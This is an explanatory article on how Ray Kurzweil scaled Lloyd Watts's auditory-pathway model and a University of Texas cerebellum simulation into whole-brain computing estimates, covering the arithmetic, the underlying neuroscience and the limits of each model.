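# Auditory-pathway and cerebellum simulations as bases for estimates of the whole brain's computing power

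## How the cost of modelling one brain region becomes an estimate for the whole brain

Researchers have tried since at least the early 1990s to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. The estimates matter mostly for forecasting, because anyone who knows roughly how quickly computers improve can use them to predict when adequate hardware should exist. That date doesn't account for how long the software will take. Nobody can measure the brain's computing power directly, so every estimate starts from something people can count or measure. One possible starting point is a program that already does the work of a small part of the brain. Researchers can measure how much computing the program uses, work out what share of the brain that part makes up, and scale up in proportion.

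In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil based part of his estimate of the human brain's computational capacity on two pieces of software. One was Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory pathway, the chain of brain regions that processes signals from the ear. The other was a University of Texas simulation of a patch of cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

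### Calculations and floating-point operations

Kurzweil measured computing power in calculations per second (cps), a unit he used loosely. He directly compared a figure in computer instructions per second with figures in cps, and then compared them all with the projected speed of IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, which he put at 3.6 × 10^14 cps. These figures measure different things. A computer instruction may add two numbers or just fetch one from memory. A supercomputer's advertised speed is usually its peak, the most operations per second it could perform with every part busy.

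Most later authors measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, defines a floating-point operation as adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Carlsmith put the V100, a processor that cost around $10,000 at the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around $1 billion, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He also warned that FLOP/s leave out memory and the speed at which data move around a machine, so a computer that reaches an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s may still be unable to run a program that does what the brain does.

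The vagueness of cps matters less because Kurzweil wanted only order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim for the nearest power of ten. At that precision, 10^14 (a hundred trillion) and 2 × 10^14 are the same answer, but 10^15 is a different one. Counting floating-point operations instead of instructions should not often change a result by more than a factor of ten.

### Scaling up from a region

The step from a region to the whole brain is one multiplication:

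whole-brain cost = cost of the regional model × (size of the brain ÷ size of the region)

The ratio in brackets is the scaling factor. For a region that makes up 1 percent of the brain, it is 100, so a model of that region that needs 10^10 FLOP/s gives a whole-brain estimate of 10^12 FLOP/s. Errors in the two inputs also multiply. If the FLOP/s figure for the model is ten times too low and the region's assumed share of the brain is ten times too high, the whole-brain estimate is a hundred times too low.

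Of the three inputs, the amount of computation the model requires is the easiest to determine, at least in principle, because a programmer can count the operations the program performs. Using the peak capacity of the machine it ran on instead gives too high a number if the program used only part of that capacity.

The second input is coverage, the share of a region's real functions that the model performs. The formula has no term for coverage and assumes that it is complete. Kurzweil pointed to implantable devices, then in testing, that measure blood glucose and release insulin, and he noted that their designers had no reason to simulate each cell of the pancreas. That is a fair argument that engineers can do an organ's job without copying its cells. But the pancreas also makes digestive enzymes, as Kurzweil mentions later in the book, and an insulin device makes none. Dividing the computing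 power such a device uses by the weight of the whole pancreas would therefore give too low a figure per gram. There is no simple correction, because the missing functions may need more or less computing power than the ones already modelled. If a model performs a tenth of what its region does, the full job might take ten times as much computing power, or a good deal more or less than that.

The third input, the region's share of the brain, depends on what one counts. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum. Kurzweil rounded the total up to 10^11, which makes no difference at this level of precision, but the distribution of neurons does matter. In Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the cerebellum has half of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its weight, since most of those neurons are small. To get a whole-brain figure from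 a complete model of the cerebellum, one would multiply the computing power it needs by 10 if scaling by weight, by 2 if scaling by Kurzweil's share of neurons, and by about 1.25 if using the count of 69 billion out of 86 billion. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of eight.

Computation may not scale with either weight or the number of neurons. One could also count synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Kurzweil's 2005 figures, 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, come to 10^14 synapses, while in the 2012 book he wrote of a quadrillion connections, or 10^15. The course notes *CS123, Intro to AI* give each of 86 billion neurons between 1,000 and 10,000 connections, which yields nearly the same range. A reasonable range is therefore 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so this count alone is uncertain by a factor of ten.

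### The functional and the mechanistic method

Carlsmith called this approach the functional method. It starts with a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up the computing power they need to get an estimate for the whole brain. He contrasted it with the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts, such as neurons and synapses, in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

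A mechanistic estimate uses counts, rates and a guess at how much arithmetic each event in the brain requires, so it doesn't need a working model of any region. The simplest version multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each one handles per second. *Brain limits*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, assumes roughly 10^15 synapses, each handling about 10 impulses per second, for a total of about 10^16 synapse operations per second. Much of the disagreement among mechanistic estimates is about whether one synapse operation equals one floating-point operation (FLOP) or a hundred, which is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith found mechanistic estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and gave the functional method less weight.

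A sound estimate from either method can show that a certain amount of computing would be enough for somebody who had the right program. It doesn't give the minimum that a machine would need, because the most efficient program for a task may work quite differently from both the brain and today's software.

A functional model of a brain region turns a given input into roughly the output the region would produce, but it contains no individual neurons. A circuit simulation contains the region's neurons and their connections, and the computer updates them one by one. In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil used an analogy to explain why he expected functional models to need less computation. The equations for a single transistor are complicated, and a circuit that multiplies two numbers uses hundreds of transistors, but one or two formulas are enough to describe the multiplication. The analogy holds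 only in part, because engineers designed the multiplying circuit and know its whole job, whereas researchers must find out what a brain region does before they can write its formula.

Kurzweil wrote that the regional estimates in his functional method came from simulation that reproduces what a region does overall "rather than simulating each neuron and interneuronal connection in that region". Watts's program fits this description, but the Texas program simulated its neurons individually, and Kurzweil scaled it up using a figure for computation per neuron. His cerebellum estimate therefore treats a circuit simulation as if it were a functional model, and it includes all the computation the Texas group used to imitate cells, whether or not the function required it.

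### From 10^14 to 10^19

Kurzweil estimated about 10^14 cps for the whole brain from Watts's model and about 10^15 cps from the cerebellum simulation. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, which was scaled up from the retina by weight. Kurzweil used a more conservative figure of 10^16 cps for the rest of the book because the study of how brain regions work was still at an early stage.

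Kurzweil took the agreement among the estimates as support for the approach, and it does offer some. If replacing brain tissue takes about the same computing power everywhere, models of unrelated regions should lead to similar totals, and these did. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates were scaled differently. Moravec scaled by weight and Kurzweil by number of neurons, and the cerebellum shows how far apart those two measures can be. All the estimates also assume that the software did all of its region's work.

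Kurzweil's highest figure, 10^19 cps, came by the mechanistic method. He thought that 10^14 to 10^16 cps would probably be enough to re-create human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. Copying a particular person's memories and personality was another matter, and for that he allowed that a computer might have to simulate individual neurons and even parts of neurons. The calculation, which the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* sets out in one line, is:

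10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19 cps

A transaction here is one signal crossing one synapse. The rate came from the time a connection needs to reset, about five milliseconds, which would allow 200 transactions per second. Kurzweil rounded this to 10^2. It is close to a maximum rate, so it suits the upper bound he wanted. If it is replaced with the 10 impulses per second from *Brain limits* and everything else stays the same, the total falls to 10^18.

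The last factor, 1,000 calculations per transaction, matters more. Kurzweil included it to account for what he called nonlinearities, the complex ways in which signals interact inside a neuron's branches before it fires. Without it, the product is 10^16, which is also his cautious working figure for functional simulation. He reached that figure by rounding up from the regional models, but it happens to equal one calculation for every signal at every synapse. His upper bound is a thousand times higher because he allowed for the possibility that a computer would have to reproduce more of the activity inside a neuron.

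### The figure in Kurzweil's later books

Kurzweil kept the number 10^14 but changed the argument for it. In *How to Create a Mind* he proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million small modules, each of which recognises one pattern. He estimated from his own experience of building pattern-recognition software that imitating one module for one cycle takes about 3,000 calculations, and he put the brain's speed at about 100 cycles per second:

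3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second × 300 million modules = 9 × 10^13, or about 10^14 cps

This is still a functional estimate, but it scales up from a module instead of a region. Two of its inputs, the number of modules and the number of calculations per cycle, are Kurzweil's own estimates, and he added that most simulations use a fraction of the 3,000 calculations he allowed. The estimate also covers only the neocortex, which Kurzweil put at 80 percent of the brain's mass in *About The Author*, a self-interview on the book's website. It therefore leaves out most of the brain's neurons, because the cerebellum alone has about four fifths of them.

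Kurzweil's 2012 calculation uses neither regional model. He described Watts's work and simulations of the cerebellum in an earlier chapter of the same book, as evidence of progress in understanding the brain, but drew no computing figure from either. He checked his result against Moravec's estimate and his own from 2005. The hearing and cerebellum models therefore support the 2012 figure at most indirectly, through his 2005 estimate. He also kept the old safety margin, and in the chapter containing the new calculation he still treated 10^16 as the conservative requirement.

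In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil returned to the cerebellum to explain how people catch a ball or sign their names without thinking about it, and he noted that it has more neurons than the neocortex. The figure of 10^14 appears in a different context. According to a list of the book's highlights on the longevity website Live Forever Club, Kurzweil recalls a 1993 debate with his mentor Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, in which he argued that a machine would need about 10^14 calculations per second to begin to emulate human intelligence. That was twelve years before the book in which he supported the figure with models of hearing and the cerebellum. If he remembers the date correctly, the two models were a later check on a number he already had.

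## Lloyd Watts's working model of the auditory pathway

Lloyd Watts, an engineer in California, began building software models of the auditory pathway in 1998, and in 2000 he founded the company Audience to sell products based on this work. He wanted to build "a machine that can hear like a human being". Kurzweil took the computation the software used to locate the source of a sound and scaled it up to the whole brain to get the 10^14 cps estimate. The estimate's reliability depends first on how much of human hearing the software covered.

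### Aims and method

In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2007), Watts repeated his argument from *Visualizing Complexity in the Brain* (2003) that neuroscientists knew enough about hearing, and computers were fast enough, for a team to start on a realistic model of the whole pathway. He expected the job to take many specialists about a decade and thought they might finish between 2015 and 2020. The software that Kurzweil described in 2005 was therefore an early part of the project.

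The 2003 paper, which Kurzweil quoted at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, also explains Watts's approach. The model had to run in real time, taking no more than a second to process a second of sound. Someone could then talk, whistle or slam a door near a microphone and immediately see how the model responded. Watts thought this would force its builders to deal with awkward sounds they wouldn't have chosen for a test. The model also had to divide sound about as finely as the ear does. The work had to start at the ear, which researchers understand well, and move inward to less understood regions. Watts warned against copying structures whose purpose nobody knew, and he built a functional model rather than a circuit simulation.

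Between 1998 and 2002, Watts built models of separate parts of the pathway and checked them with eight leading auditory neuroscientists who had done the original research. Faster personal computers helped, as clock speeds passed 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles per second, during those years. Watts (2012) recalled in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* that by 2003 a single-core 1.4 GHz computer could run and display the processes of the cochlea and brainstem in real time, "in isolation at near biological resolution".

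"In isolation" means that the computer ran the processes separately, whereas a complete model of the same stages would have to run them together and pass signals between them. According to Watts, by about 2011 a 2 GHz machine with eight virtual cores could run and display several auditory processes at once, including some from the cortex.

A 1.4 GHz core of that period could do perhaps one to four operations per cycle, so each process on these machines needed at most roughly several billion operations per second. That is well below the 10^11 cps that Kurzweil, citing Watts, gave for locating sounds as well as people do. Watts's own estimate for the whole brain was higher than the one Kurzweil derived from Watts's model. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, his slides for a 2008 workshop, Watts (2008) put the brain at about 10^16 operations per second, or 100 for each of the 10^14 synapses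 he assumed.

### The cochlea

A sound makes the eardrum vibrate, and three small bones carry the vibration to the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral in the inner ear. A membrane runs along the spiral, stiff at one end and flexible at the other, so each point on it vibrates most strongly at a particular frequency, from high at the stiff end to low at the flexible end. About 3,500 inner hair cells along the membrane turn its movement into electrical signals, and about 30,000 nerve fibres carry those signals to the brain. Each fibre responds mainly to one narrow band of frequencies.

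The cochlea also has to handle a wide range of loudness. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the amplitude of the loudest sounds people hear is about 5 million times that of the faintest. No nerve fibre can vary its firing rate over anything like that range, so the cochlea amplifies faint sounds much more than loud ones, an effect called compression. With three-to-one compression, for example, a sound pressure 1,000 times greater moves the membrane only 10 times as far. Gain control adjusts the amplification as the surroundings get louder or quieter. In some deaf people, a cochlear implant does part of this work by stimulating the nerve directly.

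Watts's software did the frequency analysis with a chain of filters. *Voice Processor based on the Human Hearing System* (Watts, Massie and colleagues, 2008) describes the version in Audience's phone chip, the Fast Cochlea Transform, as a modification of a design by the engineer Richard Lyon. Each filter removes the highest frequencies still present and passes the rest to the next filter, and the program reads the signal at many points along the chain. Readings near the start include high frequencies, while those near the end contain only low ones, much as on the membrane. A filter of this type needs only about five multiplications and four additions for each sample, or single measurement of the sound wave.

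Most audio software used the fast Fourier transform, which cuts sound into short blocks and measures the frequencies in each. Programs often updated it only every 10 milliseconds. A man's vocal cords may open and close 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds, so these programs could not show the separate pulses of his voice. The Fast Cochlea Transform updated with every sample. It also spaced its frequency channels more like the ear does, with fine pitch resolution at low frequencies and fine timing at high ones.

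Kurzweil wrote that Watts's cochlea model also reproduced compression, gain control and masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. He said the model's results could be verified directly against biological and psychophysical data, but he published no such comparison.

### The cochlear nucleus

The auditory nerve ends in the cochlear nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Its different cell types receive much the same input, but each extracts something different from it. Kurzweil's notes to *The Singularity Is Near* give a list of them taken from a diagram by Watts. Multipolar cells measure the energy at each frequency. Octopus cells detect sudden events such as clicks. Spherical bushy cells sharpen the timing of signals that will be compared between the ears, and globular bushy cells pass on both timing and loudness. The dorsal cochlear nucleus, at the back, detects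 sharp edges in the spectrum and adjusts for background noise.

A program can do these jobs without simulating cells. It can measure energy by squaring the signal in each frequency channel and averaging the result over a few milliseconds, and it can detect a click by looking for a sudden rise in many channels at once. Watts had good guidance for this stage because neuroscientists had already worked out what each type of cell responds to. Kurzweil quoted the Yale neuroscientist Gordon Shepherd's description of the cochlear nucleus as "one of the best understood regions of the brain".

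Watts's early demonstrations also included software that followed the pitches of a man and a woman speaking at the same time. Two people talking at once usually have different pitches. One way to find a pitch is to compare a signal with delayed copies of itself. A voice that repeats every 10 milliseconds matches a copy delayed by 10 milliseconds, so its pitch is 100 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

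### Finding direction from a time difference

Signals from the two ears first meet in the superior olive, a group of nuclei slightly further along the brainstem. One of these nuclei, the medial superior olive, compares when a sound reached each ear. The difference is called the interaural time difference (ITD).

Suppose a sound comes from far away, 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and treat the head as a sphere of radius *r*. The wave reaches the right ear before it draws level with the middle of the head, and the distance between those two positions is *r* sin θ, where θ is the angle to the source. To reach the left ear, the wave then has to bend around the head along an arc of length *r*θ, with θ in radians. If *c* is the speed of sound:

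ITD = (*r* ÷ *c*) × (θ + sin θ)

With a radius of 8.75 centimetres, a speed of 343 metres per second and an angle of 30 degrees (0.524 radians), the formula gives 0.0875 ÷ 343 × 1.024, or about 260 microseconds (millionths of a second). For a source directly to one side, it gives about 660 microseconds, close to the adult maximum of 700 in the Columbia University slides. People can place a sound to within a few degrees, and according to the slides, this implies that the auditory system can measure the delay to about 10 microseconds. A nerve impulse lasts around a hundred times longer.

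The classic explanation of how neurons do this is the Jeffress model, which Borisyuk covers in a survey of the physiology of hearing. Signals from each ear travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, and each neuron they reach fires most when its two inputs arrive together. For the source at 30 degrees, the most active neuron is the one whose fibres delay the right ear's signal by 260 microseconds more than the left's, which cancels the right ear's head start. The brain can then infer the sound's direction by identifying the most active neuron. Researchers have found neurons tuned to particular delays in the brainstems of chickens, but they still disagree about how closely mammals follow the same plan.

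Software can use the same principle. Suppose it takes 50,000 samples a second from each ear, one every 20 microseconds. It holds back the right ear's signal by some number of samples, *k*, multiplies it sample by sample with the left ear's signal, and adds up the products over a short stretch of sound:

match(*k*) = sum over *n* of [right(*n* − *k*) × left(*n*)]

If the delay is correct, peaks line up with peaks and troughs with troughs, so nearly all the products are positive and the sum is large. If the delay is wrong, positive and negative products partly cancel. For a 500 Hz tone from the source at 30 degrees, the score (where 1 is a perfect match) is about 0.68 with no delay and about −0.06 with a delay of 260 microseconds applied to the wrong ear. It reaches 1 with a delay of 13 samples, or 260 microseconds, applied to the correct ear, and the formula for the head converts that delay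 back into 30 degrees.

To cover every possible direction, the program has to try delays of up to 35 samples for either ear, or 71 delays in all. That takes about 3.6 million multiplications per second in each frequency channel, and about as many additions.

This method can give the wrong direction for a sound with a single frequency. A 2,000 Hz tone repeats every 500 microseconds, so a right-ear signal that is 260 microseconds early looks the same as one that is 240 microseconds late. The second reading would put the source almost as far to the left. Most natural sounds contain many frequencies, however, and only the true delay fits all of them, so the program can compare channels and reject the false match. Front and back are harder to tell apart because a source in front of the listener and its mirror image behind give the same delay. People need other cues to choose between them, such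 as the way the outer ear changes the spectrum of a sound.

Watts patented a method that needs less arithmetic. *Computation of multi-sensor time delays* (Watts, 2004) describes software that splits the signals from two sensors into frequency channels and looks for distinctive features in each. It matches a feature in one signal with the same feature in the other and subtracts the two arrival times. If a feature reaches the right microphone at 5.00 milliseconds and the left at 5.26, the delay is 260 microseconds. The program doesn't have to test 71 delays at every sample, but it must avoid pairing the wrong features. Kurzweil took his explanation of ITD in *The Singularity Is Near* from the application for this patent.

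### Loudness differences and the inferior colliculus

The head also casts a sound shadow, so a sound from the right is usually louder in the right ear. The effect is strongest at high frequencies, whose short waves don't bend easily around the head. Neurons in the lateral superior olive measure the difference in loudness by a kind of subtraction, in which signals from the ear on their own side excite them and signals from the other ear inhibit them. Software can directly subtract one ear's level in decibels from the other's in each frequency channel. A sound with twice the amplitude in the right ear gives a difference of 6 decibels.

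Kurzweil's account assigns timing to the medial superior olive and loudness to the lateral superior olive, but the division in the brain is less neat. Joris's review of the early stages of hearing with two ears identifies circuits centred on both nuclei as the places where the brain first compares timing. A program that computes each cue once, in its own module, may still locate sounds well, but it leaves out the lateral superior olive's role in comparing timing.

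The central part of the inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines the outputs of the earlier stages, and the outer part refines the estimate of location. According to Kurzweil, Watts's model included the adjustments that cells there make to the measured loudness differences. Signals then go from the inferior colliculus to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and on to the auditory cortex.

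Accounts differ on where the model stopped. In a talk printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said it covered "about fifteen regions of the human auditory system". His list in *The Singularity Is Near*, under the words "Brain regions modeled", runs from the cochlea to the auditory cortex and includes the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and memory. Kurzweil (2006) then called them fifteen regions of the auditory cortex, although most of the regions listed are in the brainstem and midbrain. Watts made a narrower claim, that by 2003 a computer could run the processes of the cochlea and brainstem. His account is the better one to rely on, since he built the software. Kurzweil's list probably describes everything in Watts's diagram of the pathway, including parts for which Watts may have had no working model.

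### What Watts and Audience tested

The most direct evidence that the model worked like human hearing would be psychoacoustic tests, in which researchers play controlled sounds and record what people can detect or tell apart, such as how far a sound has to move before they notice. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil said that Watts had put his model through such tests and that the results were "very similar" to those for people. He repeated the claim in 2006, adding that it did not prove the models perfect. Neither time did he name the tests or give scores for the model or the listeners, so readers can't tell how similar the results were, or whether the tests covered more than the simplest parts of hearing. Kurzweil disclosed in *The Singularity Is Near* that he was an adviser to the company, Audience.

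Watts demonstrated voice separation with a street-corner recording that included a nearby conversation, a passing car and a ringing phone. Software on a handset had extracted one voice from it. In another demonstration, the software separated speech from a loud siren. These examples show that it could handle difficult mixtures, but a few chosen recordings are not enough to establish a success rate, and Watts did not compare the results with the performance of human listeners.

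Kurzweil also wrote that Watts had used the model to clean up sound for speech-recognition programs, and that it could pick out one speaker from background noise. Audience worked on speech recognition in noise from 2002 to 2004, then put that work aside because, according to Watts, the company saw more commercial value in making phone calls clearer. Audience had already made that switch when Kurzweil's book came out in 2005.

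That product went through much more formal testing. Audience's first phone chip, the A1010, used two microphones. It analysed the sound with the Fast Cochlea Transform and tagged each component with features such as pitch, direction and onset time. It then grouped components with similar tags, kept the group that belonged to the caller's voice and converted it back into audio.

In March 2008 the testing firm Dynastat had listeners rate calls with the noise suppression on and off, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The tests followed an international standard for noise that changes over time, and Audience had led the work on that standard. They used six kinds of noise, including music and a single competing voice, at three noise levels. Watts and colleagues reported that the chip raised the average rating by 0.77 points, improved the ratio of speech to noise by 9 decibels (roughly eightfold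 in power), and suppressed noise by 25 decibels. Conventional methods reduce noise by 6 to 12 decibels, according to company figures in MIT Technology Review.

These results are good evidence that the chip made calls clearer, but much weaker evidence that it reproduced human hearing, because the listeners rated the sound of a phone call and nobody compared the chip's judgements with a person's. Watts listed ways in which the product had to differ from the brain. The chip used ordinary digital arithmetic on fast silicon, whereas the brain computes with slow cells and brief electrical impulses. The chip also had to turn its results back into sound for the listener, so some of its computing went on a task the brain never performs.

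Sharp put the chip in a phone that went on sale in Japan in April 2008, and by the time Audience filed to go public it had sold 135 million chips, according to RCR Wireless News' *iPhone chip supplier Audience hopes to raise $75 million in IPO* (2012). Audience claimed more in its publicity than its tests had shown. In a press release for a later chip, it described replicating the pathway from the inner ear to the cortex, and Watts told MIT Technology Review that the technology "literally replicates the human hearing system". In his workshop slides of the same year, Watts divided the pathway into levels and listed further jobs for the cortex, including extensive pattern matching, tracking objects, forming and discarding hypotheses, and associative memory.

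### What the model left out

Most of what people get from hearing depends on those later stages. According to Watts, researchers had by 2011 identified the areas of cortex responsible for separating sounds in mixtures, understanding speech in quiet and in noise, producing speech, recognising speakers and responding to music. The cochlea and brainstem processes that he could run in 2003 did not extend to any of these abilities.

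Separating mixtures is on the list even though Audience's chip was already doing it in 2008. The company had designed the chip before the studies that Watts credited with locating the process in the cortex were complete. Its grouping step used a standard engineering technique for sorting similar items together, along with cues that psychologists had found people rely on, such as shared pitch and direction. That step is better described as software for a similar task than as a model of known tissue. The computing it needed is a poor guide to how much is needed to match the cortex, because the chip only had to keep the caller's voice and remove the rest, while a person at a party can follow one conversation, switch to another and notice their own name in a third.

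Lecture slides by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo, in *The Auditory System*, show the number of cells rising from about 3,000 in the cochlea to 10 million in the primary auditory cortex. A model that covers only the early stages of the pathway therefore leaves out most of the neurons involved in hearing.

Watts's early models also lacked learning. His accounts describe fixed steps that turn sound into measurements of pitch, timing and loudness, whereas a person's hearing has to change with experience. By the formula above, a child whose head is 20 percent smaller than an adult's gets a 20 percent shorter delay for sound from the same direction, so the brain has to keep revising the link between delay and angle as the child grows. An engineer can enter a new head size, but learning the sounds of a language or a friend's voice is much harder to replace with a single setting. A program that learned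 such things would need extra computing to update what it had stored.

Kraus and White-Schwoch (2015) described an auditory pathway that carries signals in both directions between the cochlea and the cortex. They credited the older approach of studying each station's specialty with contributing a great deal to the field, and Watts's early work followed that approach. Its weakness is that a region may respond differently when it receives signals from higher regions, for example when a listener is trying to follow one voice. Kurzweil's list includes a brainstem nucleus that sends feedback to the cochlea, so the model may have had some local feedback. But the early models had no working cortex to send signals down, and tests on separate stages could not show what effect those signals would have.

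Watts wrote in 2012 that there was "much still to be discovered and implemented" in modeling the auditory pathway. His original target for a realistic model had been 2015 to 2020. In his 2012 book chapter he referred to the next decade of work, but in the abstract of a plenary talk, in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway* (Watts, 2012), he referred to the next 15 years, which would extend the work to 2027. Drakopoulos, Sabesan and colleagues later wrote in *Modeling neural coding in the auditory brain with high resolution and accuracy* that cochlea models were highly accurate but that models of the auditory brain "lag far behind".

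## The University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum

Kurzweil's cerebellum estimate began with a simulation from the laboratory of Michael Mauk, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas, first in Houston and later in Austin. Mauk and Dean Buonomano published an early version in 1994, and Mauk, Javier Medina and others developed it in papers up to about 2002. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives the project's long-term goal as understanding the cerebellum "well enough to build a computer simulation that emulates its function". Kurzweil estimated that the simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second.

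Unlike Watts, the Texas group published detailed comparisons between its model and living subjects, but almost all of them covered one small skill, closing an eyelid at the right moment.

### The circuit

The cerebellum has only a few types of neuron, and they connect in much the same pattern throughout. Mossy fibres bring in signals about the body and the outside world, such as a sound, the position of a limb or a command from the brain's motor areas. They excite granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up most of the cerebellum's huge number of cells. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres, but each fibre reaches between 400 and 1,800 granule cells, so the granule layer can respond to a great many combinations of inputs.

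Granule cells also excite Golgi cells, which in turn inhibit the granule cells. Because of this loop, a steady input such as a long tone makes some granule cells fire early and others later.

Each granule cell's output fibre, called a parallel fibre, runs through the branches of many Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the cerebellar cortex's output. A Purkinje cell receives input from about 80,000 parallel fibres. Parallel fibres also excite stellate and basket cells, which inhibit the Purkinje cells.

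Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei, clusters of neurons beneath the cortex that send the cerebellum's signals to the rest of the brain. Mossy fibres excite these nuclei directly, so the nuclei can drive a movement when the Purkinje cells fire more slowly.

The other input comes from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. Its axons, called climbing fibres, connect extensively with Purkinje cells, but each Purkinje cell receives only one climbing fibre. Many researchers think climbing fibres carry teaching signals. For example, a puff of air in the eye makes certain climbing fibres fire.

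### How the model learns

The simulation follows a theory that David Marr and James Albus proposed around 1970 and Masao Ito later developed. In this theory, when a climbing fibre fires, the parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before weaken. The next time the same inputs arrive, they excite the Purkinje cell less, so it inhibits the nuclei less and the cerebellum's output increases.

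Hausknecht, Li and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum*, give the numbers for a later version of the model that used the same learning rules. Synapse strengths range from 0 to 1. A synapse weakens by 0.0027 if its parallel fibre is active within the 100-millisecond window linked to a climbing-fibre impulse, and strengthens by 0.0003 if the fibre is active without such an impulse.

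Weakening steps are thus nine times larger than strengthening steps. If *p* is the proportion of a synapse's activity that coincides with a climbing-fibre window, its strength stays the same on average when

0.0027 × *p* = 0.0003 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.1

Each climbing-fibre impulse opens a 100-millisecond window, so when a fibre fires about once a second, the window is open about a tenth of the time. At that rate, the strengthening and weakening of active synapses balance. Faster firing weakens these synapses on average, and slower firing strengthens them. In the smaller model of 2002, climbing fibres settled at about 1.2 impulses per second without any training, close to the rate of about one per second in animals.

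The model also learns at the synapses between mossy fibres and the deep nuclei, where the Purkinje cells control the change. Active synapses strengthen if the Purkinje cells' average firing rate over the previous 50 milliseconds falls below about 40 impulses per second, and weaken if it rises above about 80. The steps are much smaller than those in the cortex, at 0.00003 up and 0.0000125 down, so learning here builds up slowly.

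### The simulated neurons and their wiring

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described a simulation with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. Mauk's group later reported that its model from 2000 had 12,000 granule cells, so nearly all of the neurons were of this type.

The program treats each neuron as a single electrical compartment that leaks charge, a standard simplification known as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage *V* changes according to

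*C* × d*V*/d*t* = −*g* × (*V* − *E*) − total synaptic current

where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, *g* is the size of the leak and *E* is the voltage towards which the leak pulls the cell. Each type of synapse adds a current equal to its maximum strength, times the fraction of it currently active, times the gap between *V* and that synapse's own target voltage. When an impulse arrives, the active fraction jumps, and then it decays exponentially.

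In a granule cell, the leak pulls the voltage towards −70 millivolts, mossy fibres pull it towards 0, and Golgi cells pull it towards −80. If the voltage climbs above the threshold of −40, the cell fires. The threshold then jumps to −20 before sinking back, which briefly makes another impulse harder to produce. The effect of one mossy-fibre impulse fades with a time constant of 55 milliseconds, so a granule cell can respond to inputs that don't arrive at exactly the same time.

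Real neurons have channels that open and close as the voltage changes, which the model replaces with the moving threshold. The model also leaves out the neurons' branches, which in Purkinje cells are among the most elaborate in the brain, so it includes none of the interactions inside them that Kurzweil allowed for in his upper bound.

Nobody has mapped every connection in a cerebellum, so the group's program drew individual connections largely at random. It was constrained by anatomical ratios, such as how many granule cells each mossy fibre contacts, and by rules about which cells lie near which. The group took the electrical properties of each cell type from published recordings and adjusted them until the simulated cells fired like real ones.

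### Learning to blink at a tone

In eyelid conditioning, an animal hears a tone and then gets a puff of air to the eye or mild electrical stimulation near the eye. At first it blinks only after the puff or stimulation. After many pairings it starts to close the eye during the tone, before the second stimulus arrives.

The task suits a cerebellar model because researchers know how the signals enter and leave the cerebellum. Experiments had shown that mossy fibres carry signals about the tone, that climbing fibres carry signals about the puff, and that one of the deep nuclei drives the learned blink. The Texas group could therefore give its model roughly the inputs a rabbit's cerebellum receives and use the output to predict the eyelid's movement.

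Li, Hausknecht and colleagues (2012) describe the procedure for the larger model in *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum*. To simulate the tone, the program made 20 of the model's 1,024 mossy fibres fire faster throughout the tone and another 30 do so briefly, as in recordings from animals. To simulate the puff, it slightly raised the voltage of the olivary cells, which usually made them fire. The predicted eyelid movement was the combined output of eight nucleus cells over five milliseconds.

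In a 2002 training run, the smaller model learned over 500 trials. At first the simulated puff reliably set off climbing-fibre impulses, which weakened the synapses that had been active just before the puff. Purkinje cells began to fire more slowly at that point in the tone, and output from the nuclei rose. The nuclei also inhibit the inferior olive, so as the blink grew, the puff excited the climbing fibres less and less. By trials 450 to 500, the climbing fibres were again firing about 1.2 times per second, and learning levelled off. Recordings from conditioned animals show the same decline. Rabbits in the accompanying experiment had 540 trials over five days before testing. The similar numbers aren't independent evidence, because the group had tuned the model's learning rates to match how quickly animals acquire the response.

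The timing of the blink is a better test. A rabbit trained with a long gap between the start of the tone and the puff blinks later. In the model, the Golgi cells make this possible by making a different set of granule cells active at each moment of the tone. A puff at 750 milliseconds weakens the synapses of the granule cells that fire just before it, but not the synapses of those that fire at 250 milliseconds.

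The table compares both versions of the model with rabbits, using the results from Li and colleagues and the limits of rabbit learning from Hausknecht and colleagues.

| Start of tone to puff | 12,000 granule cells | About 1 million granule cells | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | No learning | No learning | No learning |
| 250 ms | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| 750 ms | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
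| 1,000 ms | Unreliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| 1,150 ms | Almost none | None | Learn |
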